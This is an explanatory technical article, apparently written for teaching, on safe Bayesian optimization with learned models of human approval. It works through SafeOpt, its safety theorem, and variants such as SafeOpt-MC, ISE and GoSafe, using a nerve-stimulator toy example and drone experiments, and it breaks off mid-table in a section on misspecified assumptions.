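# Safe Exploration When Optimizing a Learned Model of Human Approval

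## What is being optimized, and what does safe mean here?

Safe exploration is the problem of searching for a good option by trial and error when some options do harm and nobody knows beforehand which ones. It arises when trials affect real people or equipment, as with medical stimulators, recommender systems and robot controllers. Often the only evidence about an option is how people react to it. A program picks an option, someone rates it or compares it with another, and the program uses the answers to estimate which options people approve of and choose the next one to try. Bayesian optimization is a common method for searches like this, where trials are few and measurements are noisy. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires that, with high probability, every option tried meets a minimum standard, not only the final one. Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for the quantity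 the program measures, but when the measurements are human ratings, that may not be the quantity people care about.

One example is a device that stimulates a patient's nerves through implanted electrodes. Its only setting, x, runs from 0 to 10. After each trial, the patient rates comfort from 0 to 10. The aim is to find the best setting without ever trying one worth less than 4.

This is a simplified version of a problem that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) posed in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*: how to choose stimulation patterns for people with spinal cord injuries without ever applying a painful one. (Their test used data from rats and measured muscle activity rather than comfort.) A later clinical study, *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* (Sarikhani, Ferleger and colleagues, 2022), came closer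 to the toy example. It let a program tune the brain stimulators of 15 patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. At each setting, the patient rated side effects from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). In the second phase, with seven patients, the program had to keep that rating below 3 while learning how far it could turn up the amplitude.

### Three functions that are easy to confuse

"Worth less than 4" is ambiguous, because three different functions could supply the number.

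The true value v(x) is how good setting x is for the patient, by whatever standard ultimately matters. The device never observes it. Approval, a(x), is the average rating the patient would give setting x if asked many times. The device doesn't observe that directly either; it gets single ratings, each equal to a(x) plus noise. The learned approval model (called the "reward model" in work on language models) is a function fitted to a finite set of ratings. Optimizers use it because a program can compute it for every setting, including untried ones.

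The rule is about v. The data are about a. And the number that the device can look up comes from the learned model.

In the tremor study, the true value is how well a patient lives with the stimulator over the years, and neurologists' tremor ratings are the form of approval that stands in for it. The program used tremor scores from a learned model, a classifier that an earlier study had trained to predict neurologists' ratings from a smartwatch's motion data. Sarikhani and colleagues checked the classifier against clinicians' scores in their own patients and got an r² of 0.69, so it accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation. That figure measures how well the learned model matches approval, not how well approval tracks true value.

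More data can reduce the errors from rating noise and from the learned approval model, but not the judgement error, a(x) − v(x). Suppose setting 6 has a true value of 3 and an approval of 6, and single ratings scatter around 6 with a standard deviation of 1. One rating might be 7.5, but the average of a hundred will almost certainly lie between 5.7 and 6.3. The learned model's error also shrinks, at least near settings that have ratings, provided that the fitted family contains a function close to a. The judgement error stays at 3 points. Another thousand comfort ratings would give a more precise estimate of the approval, but setting 6 would still break the rule.

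Such a gap can arise even when everyone is careful. According to *Deep brain–machine interfaces*, stimulation at 130 Hz, a common choice for Parkinson's disease, clearly relieves symptoms but may worsen gait, balance and speech in the long run. A patient who honestly rates the setting on the first afternoon can't yet know whether it will cause these problems.

Even the noise may take many trials to average out. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, gathered published effects of stimulation and drugs within individual patients and found that most were smaller than half a standard deviation of the noise. In one brain-stimulation experiment, the effect was 0.185 standard deviations. By simple arithmetic, more than a hundred trials are needed to reduce the standard error of the average to half that effect.

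### Gaussian process regression

After two trials, the device has ratings for only two settings on the dial. To predict the ratings at all the others, it needs a surrogate, a statistical model that uses the trials so far to make each prediction with a realistic margin of error. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function's values at any finite set of settings as jointly normal. Ratings at some settings then change the predictions at others by the ordinary rules for conditioning normal variables.

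How far they shift depends on the kernel, k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at two settings. A popular kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the standard deviation before any data and ℓ, the length scale, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With s = 2 and ℓ = 2, settings one step apart have a correlation of 0.88, settings two steps apart 0.61, and settings six steps apart about 0.01.

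After t trials, the predicted mean and variance at a setting x are

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

yₜ is the list of ratings, kₜ(x) is the list of covariances between x and each setting already tried, Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among the tried settings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the variance of the rating noise. The formulas assume a mean of zero before any data, so with comfort ratings one subtracts a starting guess (say 5) and adds it back at the end.

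Now the two trials. The patient rates setting 2 at 8 and setting 4 at 7, so yₜ = (3, 2) after subtracting 5. Let λ = 1. The matrix Kₜ + λI has 5 on the diagonal and 2.43 off it, and multiplying its inverse by yₜ gives the weights 0.531 and 0.142. The prediction at any setting is then

5 + 0.531 · k(2, x) + 0.142 · k(4, x)

At setting 5 the two covariances are 1.30 and 3.53, so the mean is 5 + 0.69 + 0.50 = 6.19. The variance there falls from 4 to 1.46, a standard deviation of 1.21. The same sums for two other settings:

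| Setting | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean − 1 SD | Mean − 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.38 | 0.80 | 6.57 | 5.77 |
| 5 | 6.19 | 1.21 | 4.98 | 3.77 |
| 8 | 5.10 | 1.98 | 3.12 | 1.14 |

Between the two trials, the prediction has a fairly small standard deviation. At setting 8, it is almost back to the starting guess of 5 ± 2, because no nearby setting has a rating. The variance formula doesn't include the ratings, so the standard deviations would be the same if the patient had answered 2 and 1 instead of 8 and 7. They depend on where the trials were and on the kernel, so surprising answers don't widen them unless someone also changes the kernel.

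### How wild may the function be?

No finite number of ratings can rule out a narrow range of painful settings between two comfortable ones. Ruling it out requires assumptions about the function, and safe Bayesian optimization mostly relies on two.

The simpler one is a Lipschitz constant, a limit L on the slope: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|, where f is the function being learned. If comfort can change by at most 1 point per step of the dial, and setting 4 is known to be worth at least 7 points, then every setting from 4 to 7 is worth at least 4 points. With a limit of 3 points per step, that guarantee holds only up to setting 5. A doctor could at least argue about whether 1 or 3 is the right limit.

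The other assumption uses the kernel. Each kernel comes with its own collection of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, made up of weighted sums f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) and the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm of a sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and it measures how complex the function is by that kernel's standard. In the example, the lowest-norm curve that passes exactly through 8 at setting 2 and 7 at setting 4 has a norm of 1.5 (again after subtracting 5). To fall from 8 to 2 over the same stretch, a curve needs a norm of at least 3.4. So someone who assumes ‖f‖ ≤ 2 has ruled out the plunge. Unlike a slope limit, though, that number has no obvious clinical meaning. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, went through the known ways of characterizing the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a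 usable upper limit.

A bound on the norm turns the surrogate's standard deviation into a guaranteed limit on its error. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that, with noise-free data, the standard deviation at x equals the largest error the predicted mean can make there over all functions of norm 1. If the norm is at most B, the error is therefore at most B standard deviations. The function can be one fixed, unknown curve rather than a random draw from the Gaussian process, and a fixed curve is a more natural way to think about a particular patient.

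With noisy ratings the multiplier has to grow. The confidence bounds take the form

μₜ₋₁(x) ± βₜ σₜ₋₁(x)

and a standard choice of the multiplier, which Fiedler and colleagues describe as the one most analyses use, is

βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

B accounts for the complexity of the function, and the remaining terms in the multiplier account for chance errors in the ratings. R is the scale of the noise, δ is the acceptable failure probability, and γₜ₋₁ is the maximum information gain, the most that t − 1 trials could reveal about the function. With this multiplier, the bounds contain the function at every setting and time simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee needs to be much stronger than a separate 95% interval for each setting because the device searches for settings with high lower bounds.

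The drawback is that the intervals are wide. Fiedler and colleagues also give a version of βₜ that a program can compute from the trials. With B = 2, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and the two trials above, it is about 5.0. The lower bound at setting 3, halfway between two settings that the patient liked, is then 7.38 − 5.0 × 0.80, or about 3.4. Even setting 2, which the patient rated 8, has a lower bound of only 3.2. Two good ratings are therefore not enough to certify any setting, which is one reason why safe methods need a safe seed, a few settings known to be acceptable before the search begins. The safety of the device depends heavily on the multiplier. If it were 2, setting 3 would pass easily and setting 5 would just miss.

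### Regret

Safety is half of the aim; the other half is to find a good setting without wasting trials. Regret measures the waste. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall of every trial against the best option x*:

R_T = Σₜ (f(x*) − f(xₜ)), for t from 1 to T

Simple regret, f(x*) − maxₜ f(xₜ), is the gap in value between the best possible setting and the best one tried so far. Say the best setting is worth 9 and the device tries settings worth 7, 8 and 8.5. Cumulative regret is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, and simple regret is 0.5. Cumulative regret is the better measure if the patient has to live through months of tuning, while simple regret is better if one afternoon's session fixes a setting for years.

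In a safe search, f(x*) usually can't be the value of the best setting on the whole dial, because a band of harmful settings may lie between that setting and the safe seed. It is fairer to measure regret against the reachable optimum, the best setting that certified steps can reach from the seed. Sui and colleagues measured simple regret this way in their 2015 simulations, and a standard algorithm with no safety rule had negative regret because it crossed unsafe settings to reach a better one. Low regret therefore doesn't show that a search was safe. If the reachable optimum is worth 9, one trial worth 1 in a run of a thousand adds 8 points to cumulative regret, or only 0.008 per trial, even though that trial may have been agony.

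### When people compare instead of rate

Many people find it easier to say which of two settings they prefer than to say whether today's rating of 6 means the same as last week's. In the trial described in *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives*, participants with spinal cord injuries used one stimulation setting at home for a whole day, then reported in an online survey whether they preferred it to the previous day's. The researchers fitted preference maps to the answers, so those maps are also learned approval models. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* compares the procedure to trying on glasses and warns that patients' conditions and needs change over time, which applies equally to ratings. Defining approval as a patient's average answer over many repetitions of a question makes sense only while the patient's judgement stays the same.

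The usual way from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a utility u and sets

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

When two options have equal utility, the person is equally likely to prefer either. If the utilities differ by 1, the chance that the person prefers the option with higher utility is 73%, and if they differ by 3, it is 95%. The formula uses only differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction, and a threshold such as 4 has no meaning until something else sets the zero point of the scale.

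*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) uses this logistic form for the utility to be maximized, and separate functions and thresholds for safety. For example, a patient might compare how well two settings help with gripping, and report discomfort on an ordinary scale.

### Kinds of safety requirement

"Safe" has several meanings in this literature, and a method that meets one of them can fail another badly. The rule in the example is hard safety:

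P(f(xₜ) ≥ h for every trial t) ≥ 1 − δ

with the safety threshold h = 4. The probability applies to the whole run, and a single violation anywhere counts as failure. SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, aims at this.

Much of the work on reinforcement learning (programs that learn how to act from rewards) uses a looser requirement than hard safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. One of the most popular limits the expected total cost of a run, where cost might be the number of violations. For example, one device might commit exactly five violations in every run of 100 trials, while another commits none in 95% of its runs and 100 in the remaining 5%. Both average five per run, so a limit on the average treats them alike. But the second device satisfies hard safety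 with δ = 0.05, because only 5% of its runs contain any violations, while the first fails because all of its runs do.

The chance of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations, so a limit of 0.05 expected violations per run ensures hard safety with δ = 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that a cumulative constraint with a suitable cost implies the probabilistic one, although the two are not equivalent.

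Limiting the risk of each trial separately gives weak protection over many trials. If each trial has an independent 5% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in a hundred trials is 99.4%. In their 2018 comparison, Sui and colleagues included a rival method that controlled risk only trial by trial. To put it on an equal footing, they divided the permitted risk of 10% by the number of trials. The resulting limit was so strict that the method never found the best option.

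Hard safety is also difficult to confirm from experience. In the same work, the algorithm chose electrode patterns for one tetraplegic patient over ten weeks and 564 trials, and none was unsafe. This is encouraging about the risk per trial, but it is only one run, and the guarantee is about whole runs.

Even hard safety constrains only f(x), which is an average, and not each experience. A setting with an average comfort of 4.5 obeys the rule, but if ratings have a standard deviation of 1, about three in ten will fall below 4.

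Other requirements are deliberately weaker. Fiedler and colleagues mention methods that allow a few crashes, because a crashed robot may only mean a wasted run, and "conservative" methods that explore cautiously from a default strategy. In ordinary constrained optimization, only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint, and the search can violate it as often as is useful. That would be a sensible way to tune the device on a simulated patient, but with a real patient the trials themselves cause the harm.

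## How does safe Bayesian optimization avoid unsafe trials?

Sui and colleagues designed SafeOpt to keep a list of options certified as safe, try only options on that list, and use each result to add to the list. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, calls SafeOpt's use of confidence bounds the most popular way to identify safe options. Most later methods keep the overall scheme and change one or two steps.

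The original version maximizes a function f and also uses f to define safety. A trial at x is safe if f(x) ≥ h. For the stimulator, f is the patient's average comfort rating (that is, approval) and h is 4.

### The safe set

The search must start from a safe seed, S₀, which is a set of options already known to be safe. Suppose a clinician already knows that settings 1.5 and 2 are comfortable. SafeOpt works on a finite list of options, so suppose also that the dial moves in half-steps.

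Each round t starts with new confidence bounds:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ [μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x)]

This interval runs from lowₜ(x) to upₜ(x) and has width wₜ(x). Because it is intersected with the previous interval, its bounds never loosen, so a certified setting stays certified. For settings in the seed, the interval starts as [h, ∞).

SafeOpt then extends the safe set with the slope limit L:

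Sₜ = ⋃ { x′ : lowₜ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h }, over all x in Sₜ₋₁

Say the lower bound at setting 2 is 6, and L is 2 points per step of the dial. Comfort at any other setting x′ is then at least 6 − 2|x′ − 2|, which is 4 or more between 1 and 3. The device may use any setting from 1 to 3, although nobody has tried 3. If it tries 3 and the lower bound there becomes 5, the safe set extends to 3.5, since 5 − 2 × 0.5 = 4. The steps get shorter as comfort approaches the threshold, and a setting whose lower bound is exactly 4 adds no new settings to the safe set.

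### Choosing the next trial

Many certified settings aren't worth a trial. SafeOpt considers only those that could be the best one or could lead to new safe settings. The possible maximizers are

Mₜ = { x ∈ Sₜ : upₜ(x) ≥ the largest lowₜ(x′) in Sₜ }

A setting drops out of Mₜ when its upper bound is below another certified setting's lower bound. For the possible expanders, let gₜ(x) be the number of settings x′ outside Sₜ for which upₜ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h. Then

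Gₜ = { x ∈ Sₜ : gₜ(x) > 0 }

These are the settings that would enlarge the safe set if their comfort turned out to be as high as the upper bound allows. The next trial is the most uncertain setting in either set:

xₜ = argmax wₜ(x), over x in Mₜ ∪ Gₜ

Suppose repeated trials at 1.5 and 2 have produced these bounds:

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Possible maximizer? | Possible expander? |
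|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 | no | yes |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 | no | no |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| 2.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 2.2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 4.0 | yes | yes |

Setting 1 can't be the best, because its upper bound is below the 6.0 guaranteed at setting 2, but a good result there could certify setting 0.5. Setting 1's own lower bound is below 4, so it is certified only because it is close to setting 2. Trying setting 2 can't certify any new settings, since the nearest uncertified ones are 1.5 steps away and 6.8 − 3 is less than 4. The device tries setting 3, which has the widest interval.

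A simpler rule, called Safe-UCB, picks the certified setting with the highest upper bound. It is just as safe as SafeOpt, but it would ignore setting 1 while other settings looked better, and so might never discover what lies below it. Sui and colleagues compared Safe-UCB with SafeOpt on 100 random functions that matched the model's assumptions, with 100 seeds for each. SafeOpt had lower regret on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes left low-value settings at the edge of the safe set untested and got stuck at a local optimum.

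The search can stop when every width in Mₜ ∪ Gₜ is at most some tolerance ε. SafeOpt then recommends x̂ₜ, the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

### The safety theorem

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these statements hold:

f(xₜ) ≥ h for every t ≥ 1

f(x̂ₜ) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*

The first is hard safety: no violation in the whole run. The second means that after enough trials, t*, the recommended setting is within ε of the reachable optimum f*_ε. The assumptions are:

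- The list of options is finite.
- The seed contains at least one option, and everything in it really is safe.
- f never changes faster than L, and the user knows L.
- f belongs to the kernel's RKHS, and the user knows an upper limit on its norm.
- The noise averages zero whatever happened in earlier trials, and it never exceeds a known size.
- The multiplier βₜ is large enough for that norm, that noise and the chosen δ.

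The proof also assumes that f does not change during the search and that f is the quantity that must stay above h.

Safety takes one line to prove. Suppose the confidence bounds contain f at every option and every time. Any x′ in the safe set got there through some x with lowₜ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h, so

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ lowₜ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

The first step uses the slope limit, the second uses the bounds, and the third is the definition of Sₜ. SafeOpt tries only members of Sₜ, so if the seed and L are correct, a violation can happen only if the bounds fail, which has probability at most δ.

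This argument doesn't depend on Mₜ, Gₜ or the choice of the widest interval, so any rule for choosing among certified options would be equally safe. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) builds its error bounds differently, but its safety proof also relies only on sampling inside the safe set. The safety of a method of this kind therefore depends on the bounds, the slope limit and the seed.

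The second statement needs a longer argument. As long as the safe set stays the same, Mₜ and Gₜ can only shrink, and each trial goes to their most uncertain member. The maximum information gain limits how long any of those intervals can stay wide. Once all of them are narrower than ε, either the next update certifies something new or the search has already certified everything it can reach. The safe set can only grow a finite number of times, so the process ends. Written with this multiplier βₜ, t* is the smallest t for which

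t / (βₜ² γₜ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ)

where N is the number of settings that would be reachable with perfect measurements, and λ is the noise variance.

Even with the fairly small multiplier that most recent analyses use, the formula gives more than 30,000 trials for the stimulator. This assumes the kernel and noise used so far (s = 2, ℓ = 2, λ = 1), a norm of at most 2, δ = 0.05, ten reachable settings and a tolerance of one whole comfort point. The guarantee of finding a good setting is therefore of little use in an afternoon at a clinic, but the safety guarantee applies from the first trial.

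The multiplier in the 2015 theorem is impractical too. For the same numbers, it is about 80 on the first trial, and an interval of 80 standard deviations either way would certify almost nothing as safe. The formula in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), adapted from later theory, gives about 10, and the now-standard version gives 4.8. Many experiments fix the multiplier at 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that a constant roughly limits the chance of failure per trial, not over the whole run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* states that such shortcuts often invalidate the guarantee, though the resulting behaviour may still be usefully cautious.

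### The reachable optimum

To define what the search can reach, Sui and colleagues imagine an algorithm that knows f to within ε at every certified option. From a set S, one step of certification gives

R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x : f(x′) − ε − L · |x − x′| ≥ h for some x′ in S }

Repeating the step from S₀ until nothing changes gives the reachable set, and f*_ε is the highest value of f in it.

Suppose the patient's comfort is 7 at setting 3, falls to 3 at setting 5.5 and climbs to 8.5 at setting 9. Setting 9 is safe and better than anything near the seed, but SafeOpt will never try it. Small steps from the seed would have to pass through settings near 5.5, where a correct lower bound on comfort can't reach 4. SafeOpt can't jump across those settings either, because a slope limit of 2 allows a steep drop at every uncertified setting on the way.

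A stretch of safe settings can also block the search. On a dial with half-steps, the comfort that can be guaranteed drops by 2 × 0.5 = 1 point from one setting to the next, so a setting needs a comfort of at least 5 + ε to certify its neighbour. If comfort is a steady 4.8 from setting 4 to setting 5, every setting in that stretch is safe, but the search stops at 4. Steps of 0.1 would help because the drop would be only 0.2 points per step, but there would be more settings to certify and probably more trials. A smaller L would help as well, but if the real slope is steeper than L, the certificates no longer guarantee safety.

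How much this matters depends on the shape of f, which nobody knows in advance. A search that ends at a comfort of 7 produces the same observations whether or not setting 9 would have given 8.5.

### Tests on film ratings and spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on two existing data sets, replaying recorded answers instead of running new trials. Both tests also included Safe-UCB and GP-UCB, a standard algorithm with no safety rule that picks whichever option has the highest upper bound.

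The first data set, MovieLens-100k, contains ratings from 1 to 5 of 1,682 films by 943 people. The researchers used one group of users to learn 20 numerical features for each film, which then served as the kernel for new users. For each new user, an algorithm recommended up to 300 of the films that person had rated, one at a time, and received the person's actual rating after each. A film counted as unsafe if its rating was below the average of all ratings.

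GP-UCB made its first unsafe recommendation considerably sooner than SafeOpt and Safe-UCB. For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth choice, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. When the researchers let the algorithms continue after a violation, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB made unsafe recommendations only very rarely. The theorem can't rule these out here, because real people's tastes needn't follow a linear function of 20 features.

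The film test is the closest of the original tests to learning from human approval, but it can't reveal errors in judgement because it counted a film as safe if the person had rated it highly. Approval and true value were therefore the same by definition.

The second data set contained 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, using 126 different electrode configurations. Four numbers gave the positions of the cathode and anode in each configuration. The muscle response had to stay above a threshold. GP-UCB violated this constraint rather quickly, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB covered a large part of the reachable set.

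This test somewhat favored the algorithms because the researchers fitted the kernel to the experimental data. Those data don't exist yet in a new patient's first session, and using a kernel from other patients is risky because, according to Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, sensitivity to stimulation settings differs between patients.

### Separating safety from the objective

Using the same function to find good settings and to judge their safety is a serious limitation when that function is approval. In the earlier example, setting 6 has an approval of 6 but a true value of 3. This judgement error makes the setting attractive and also lets it pass the safety test.

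SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints"), by Berkenkamp and colleagues, has an objective f and separate safety functions g₁, …, g_q, each of which must stay at or above zero. Every trial returns a noisy measurement of all of them, and the surrogate gives bounds for each. An option is certified only if it passes on every safety function:

Sₜ = ⋂ᵢ ⋃ { x′ : lowₜ(x, i) − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0 }, with the union over all x in Sₜ₋₁

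where lowₜ(x, i) is the lower bound on gᵢ(x). The possible maximizers depend on the bounds for f, the possible expanders on the bounds for the gᵢ, and the next trial is the option with the widest interval for any of the functions. The theorem carries over, with the norm limit now applying to all the functions and a seed that satisfies every constraint.

The safety part of the proof uses only the bounds on the constraints gᵢ. So if the objective is a patient's approval and the patient is badly mistaken, the search may settle on a poor setting, but it still respects the constraints. For the stimulator, a constraint might limit measured muscle spasms or changes in heart rate. Such a constraint could keep the device away from setting 6 however much the patient likes it, as long as the harm shows up in the measurement. Asking the same patient "how safe does this feel?" would offer less protection,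 because the patient's judgments of approval and safety could be wrong for the same reason.

Berkenkamp and colleagues found out how much the choice of constraint matters when they tuned the controller of a small quadrotor drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In the first experiment, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm adjusted two settings of a simple controller. Settings counted as safe if they performed not much worse than the initial ones. The researchers deliberately chose a range that included settings certain to cause a crash. After 30 flights, the algorithm had found settings that gave a fast, smooth response, and it had never violated the safety constraint.

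The second experiment used a more sophisticated controller and measured performance by how closely the drone tracked its target position. Settings again counted as safe if they performed well enough. The algorithm certified increasingly aggressive settings as safe, and these followed the target quickly but amplified measurement noise. The drone crashed, and the researchers stopped the experiment. Tracking error was a reasonable measure of performance but a poor predictor of a crash.

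The researchers then added a separate safety constraint requiring the drone's angular velocity to stay at or below 0.5 radians per second. The search stopped expanding before it violated any limit, and it found better performance by increasing the damping instead. In another experiment, the drone flew circles with a radius of one metre at 1 metre per second, with limits on both angular velocity and average tracking error, and the algorithm again tried only safe settings. The researchers also treated speed as an extra input to the kernel, which let them reuse results from slow flights to certify settings for faster ones. They raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second while staying within the limits.

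These flights used a fixed multiplier of 2 and no slope limit, so they are evidence for the practical method more than for the theorem. The crash also shows that a separate constraint only covers harms that someone has thought to measure. The researchers chose the limit on angular velocity after seeing what the first version of the constraint missed.

### Doing without a slope limit

Users of SafeOpt have to supply the Lipschitz constant L, which is hard to get right. The search barely expands if L is too high, and the algorithm may certify harmful options if it is too low. In 2015, Sui and colleagues suggested an alternative rule that certifies an option when its own lower bound is above the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues adopted this rule for their drone.

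Sₜ = S₀ ∪ { x : lowₜ(x, i) ≥ 0 for every i }

Safety follows more directly than before, since f(x) can't be below a correct lower bound. But Berkenkamp and colleagues no longer had a proof that the search eventually explores everything it safely can. With the slope limit, they could determine in advance which options were reachable. Without it, which options are reachable depends on how the surrogate generalizes from noisy data, and this varies from run to run.

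Another option is to calculate the slope limit from assumptions that the user has to make anyway. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use the fact that the norm limits how much a function can differ between two options:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2(k(x, x) − k(x, x′)))

For the stimulator's kernel and a norm of 2, this allows settings one step apart to differ by up to 1.94 points, almost the same as the 2 points allowed by L = 2. Settings five steps apart can differ by up to 5.5 points, compared with 10 under the slope limit. The user has one fewer number to guess but still needs a limit on the norm.

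Information-theoretic methods also change how the algorithm chooses its trials. SafeOpt picks the most uncertain candidate, but uncertainty about comfort at setting 3 matters for expansion only if it helps to decide whether other settings are safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), measure that directly. For any setting z, the surrogate gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The entropy

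H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum, 0.69, when p is one half. Their algorithm, ISE, picks the certified setting x where a trial is expected to reduce the entropy at some other setting z the most:

xₜ = argmax over x in Sₜ of maxᶻ { H(z) − E[H(z) after a trial at x] }

The expectation has no exact formula, so they replace H with a close approximation for which it does.

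In the first example, the two ratings were 8 at setting 2 and 7 at setting 4. Given these ratings, the surrogate assigns setting 5 a 3.5% chance of being unsafe, with an entropy of 0.15, and setting 8 a 29% chance, with an entropy of 0.60. There is much more to learn about setting 8, but another trial at setting 4 would be expected to reduce its entropy by only about 0.001 because the two settings are too far apart. The same trial would be expected to reduce the entropy at setting 5 by about 0.02. The rule therefore favours trials that help determine whether options just beyond the edge of the safe set are safe, without requiring an explicit definition of that edge.

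In the same work, Bottero and colleagues showed how a poor choice of L slows the alternative. They ran the exploration part of StageOpt, a relative of SafeOpt that expands the safe set before optimizing, on a function that falls towards the threshold without reaching it. The algorithm soon found no possible expanders when L was too high. When L was too low, it treated nearly every option as an expander and wasted trials far from the edge of the safe set.

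Their first theorem showed only that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually vanishes. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) proves a result closer to SafeOpt's. On a finite list of options, the algorithm eventually certifies the whole reachable set, defined as every option that any surrogate with correct bounds would certify once its uncertainty across the current safe set was within ε. This version, ISE-BO, also searches for the best option. At each step, it picks the trial that would reveal the most about either safety elsewhere or the highest achievable value.

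On 50 random test functions, ISE-BO and SafeOpt had about the same regret and the same very low rate of violations, while a similar search without a safety rule violated the constraint almost 400 times as often. ISE-BO did better in four- and six-dimensional tests where measurements were noisier in one half of the space, because its rule, unlike SafeOpt's, accounts for the noise. That could be useful with human ratings, since people may judge some options much less consistently than others.

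None of this makes the methods assumption-free: Bottero and colleagues stress that their guarantee still depends on the kernel and the norm.

### Crossing a harmful gap

All of these methods stay within the region connected to the seed. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for robots that can sometimes leave this region. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event in which someone chooses the settings and the result is either safe or unsafe. But a robot's trial takes time, and a controller that is about to drop something can often be replaced before it does.

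GoSafe works in three stages and returns to the earlier ones whenever there is something new to explore in them. It first runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting position. Then it also varies the starting position to learn which controllers are safe from which states, and keeps these controllers as backups. In the third stage, it tries controllers from anywhere in the search space, including uncertified ones, while monitoring the robot's state. If the state reaches the border of the region where a backup is available, GoSafe switches to the backup and marks the trial as a failure. If the trial finishes without a switch, GoSafe adds the new controller to the safe set, and SafeOpt can explore its surroundings.

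Baumann and colleagues proved that GoSafe has the same high-probability safety guarantee as SafeOpt, given constant monitoring and a limit on how fast the outcome changes with the starting state. GoSafe finds the best controller overall only if that controller never takes the robot to the border of the region covered by backups, because GoSafe would otherwise interrupt it every time.

GoSafe was tested on a Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on a rotating arm, with two controller settings to tune. The global search began after 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials to learn about backups. GoSafe cut most of the global search trials short, but it eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. A rival method that does not penalize failures found a similarly good controller in 28 trials in one run, dropping the pole 10 times, and in 18 trials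 in another, dropping it 7 times.

The approach transfers to the stimulator only if harm builds up gradually and someone can detect it early. A device could raise the current slowly and return to setting 2 when the patient presses a button. But a comfort rating given after the trial comes too late for that, and some harms happen too fast for anyone to react. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge warn that slightly too much current in the wrong place is enough to start a seizure. In such cases, the device can reach a good setting beyond a harmful band only if a clinician has independent grounds for adding that setting to the seed.

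## When does the safety guarantee fail because the model is wrong?

SafeOpt's safety theorem guarantees that violations are unlikely if its assumptions hold, but the algorithm doesn't check them. When an assumption is false, SafeOpt still computes its bounds and certifies options as usual, so a false certificate looks the same as a correct one.

### From a wrong assumption to an unsafe trial

Suppose the patient has rated settings 2 and 4 of the stimulator 25 times each, with averages of 8 and 7, and has never tried setting 3. The assumptions are a length scale ℓ of 2, a norm of at most B = 2, a noise scale R of 1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05. The surrogate then predicts a comfort of 7.7 at setting 3, with a lower bound of 5.5. The threshold is 4, so the device may try it. Changing one assumption at a time, with the same ratings, gives very different answers:

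| Assumptions | Lower bound at setting 3 | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ = 2, B = 2, R = 1 | 5.5 | yes |
| ℓ = 1 instead of 2 | 0.6 | no |
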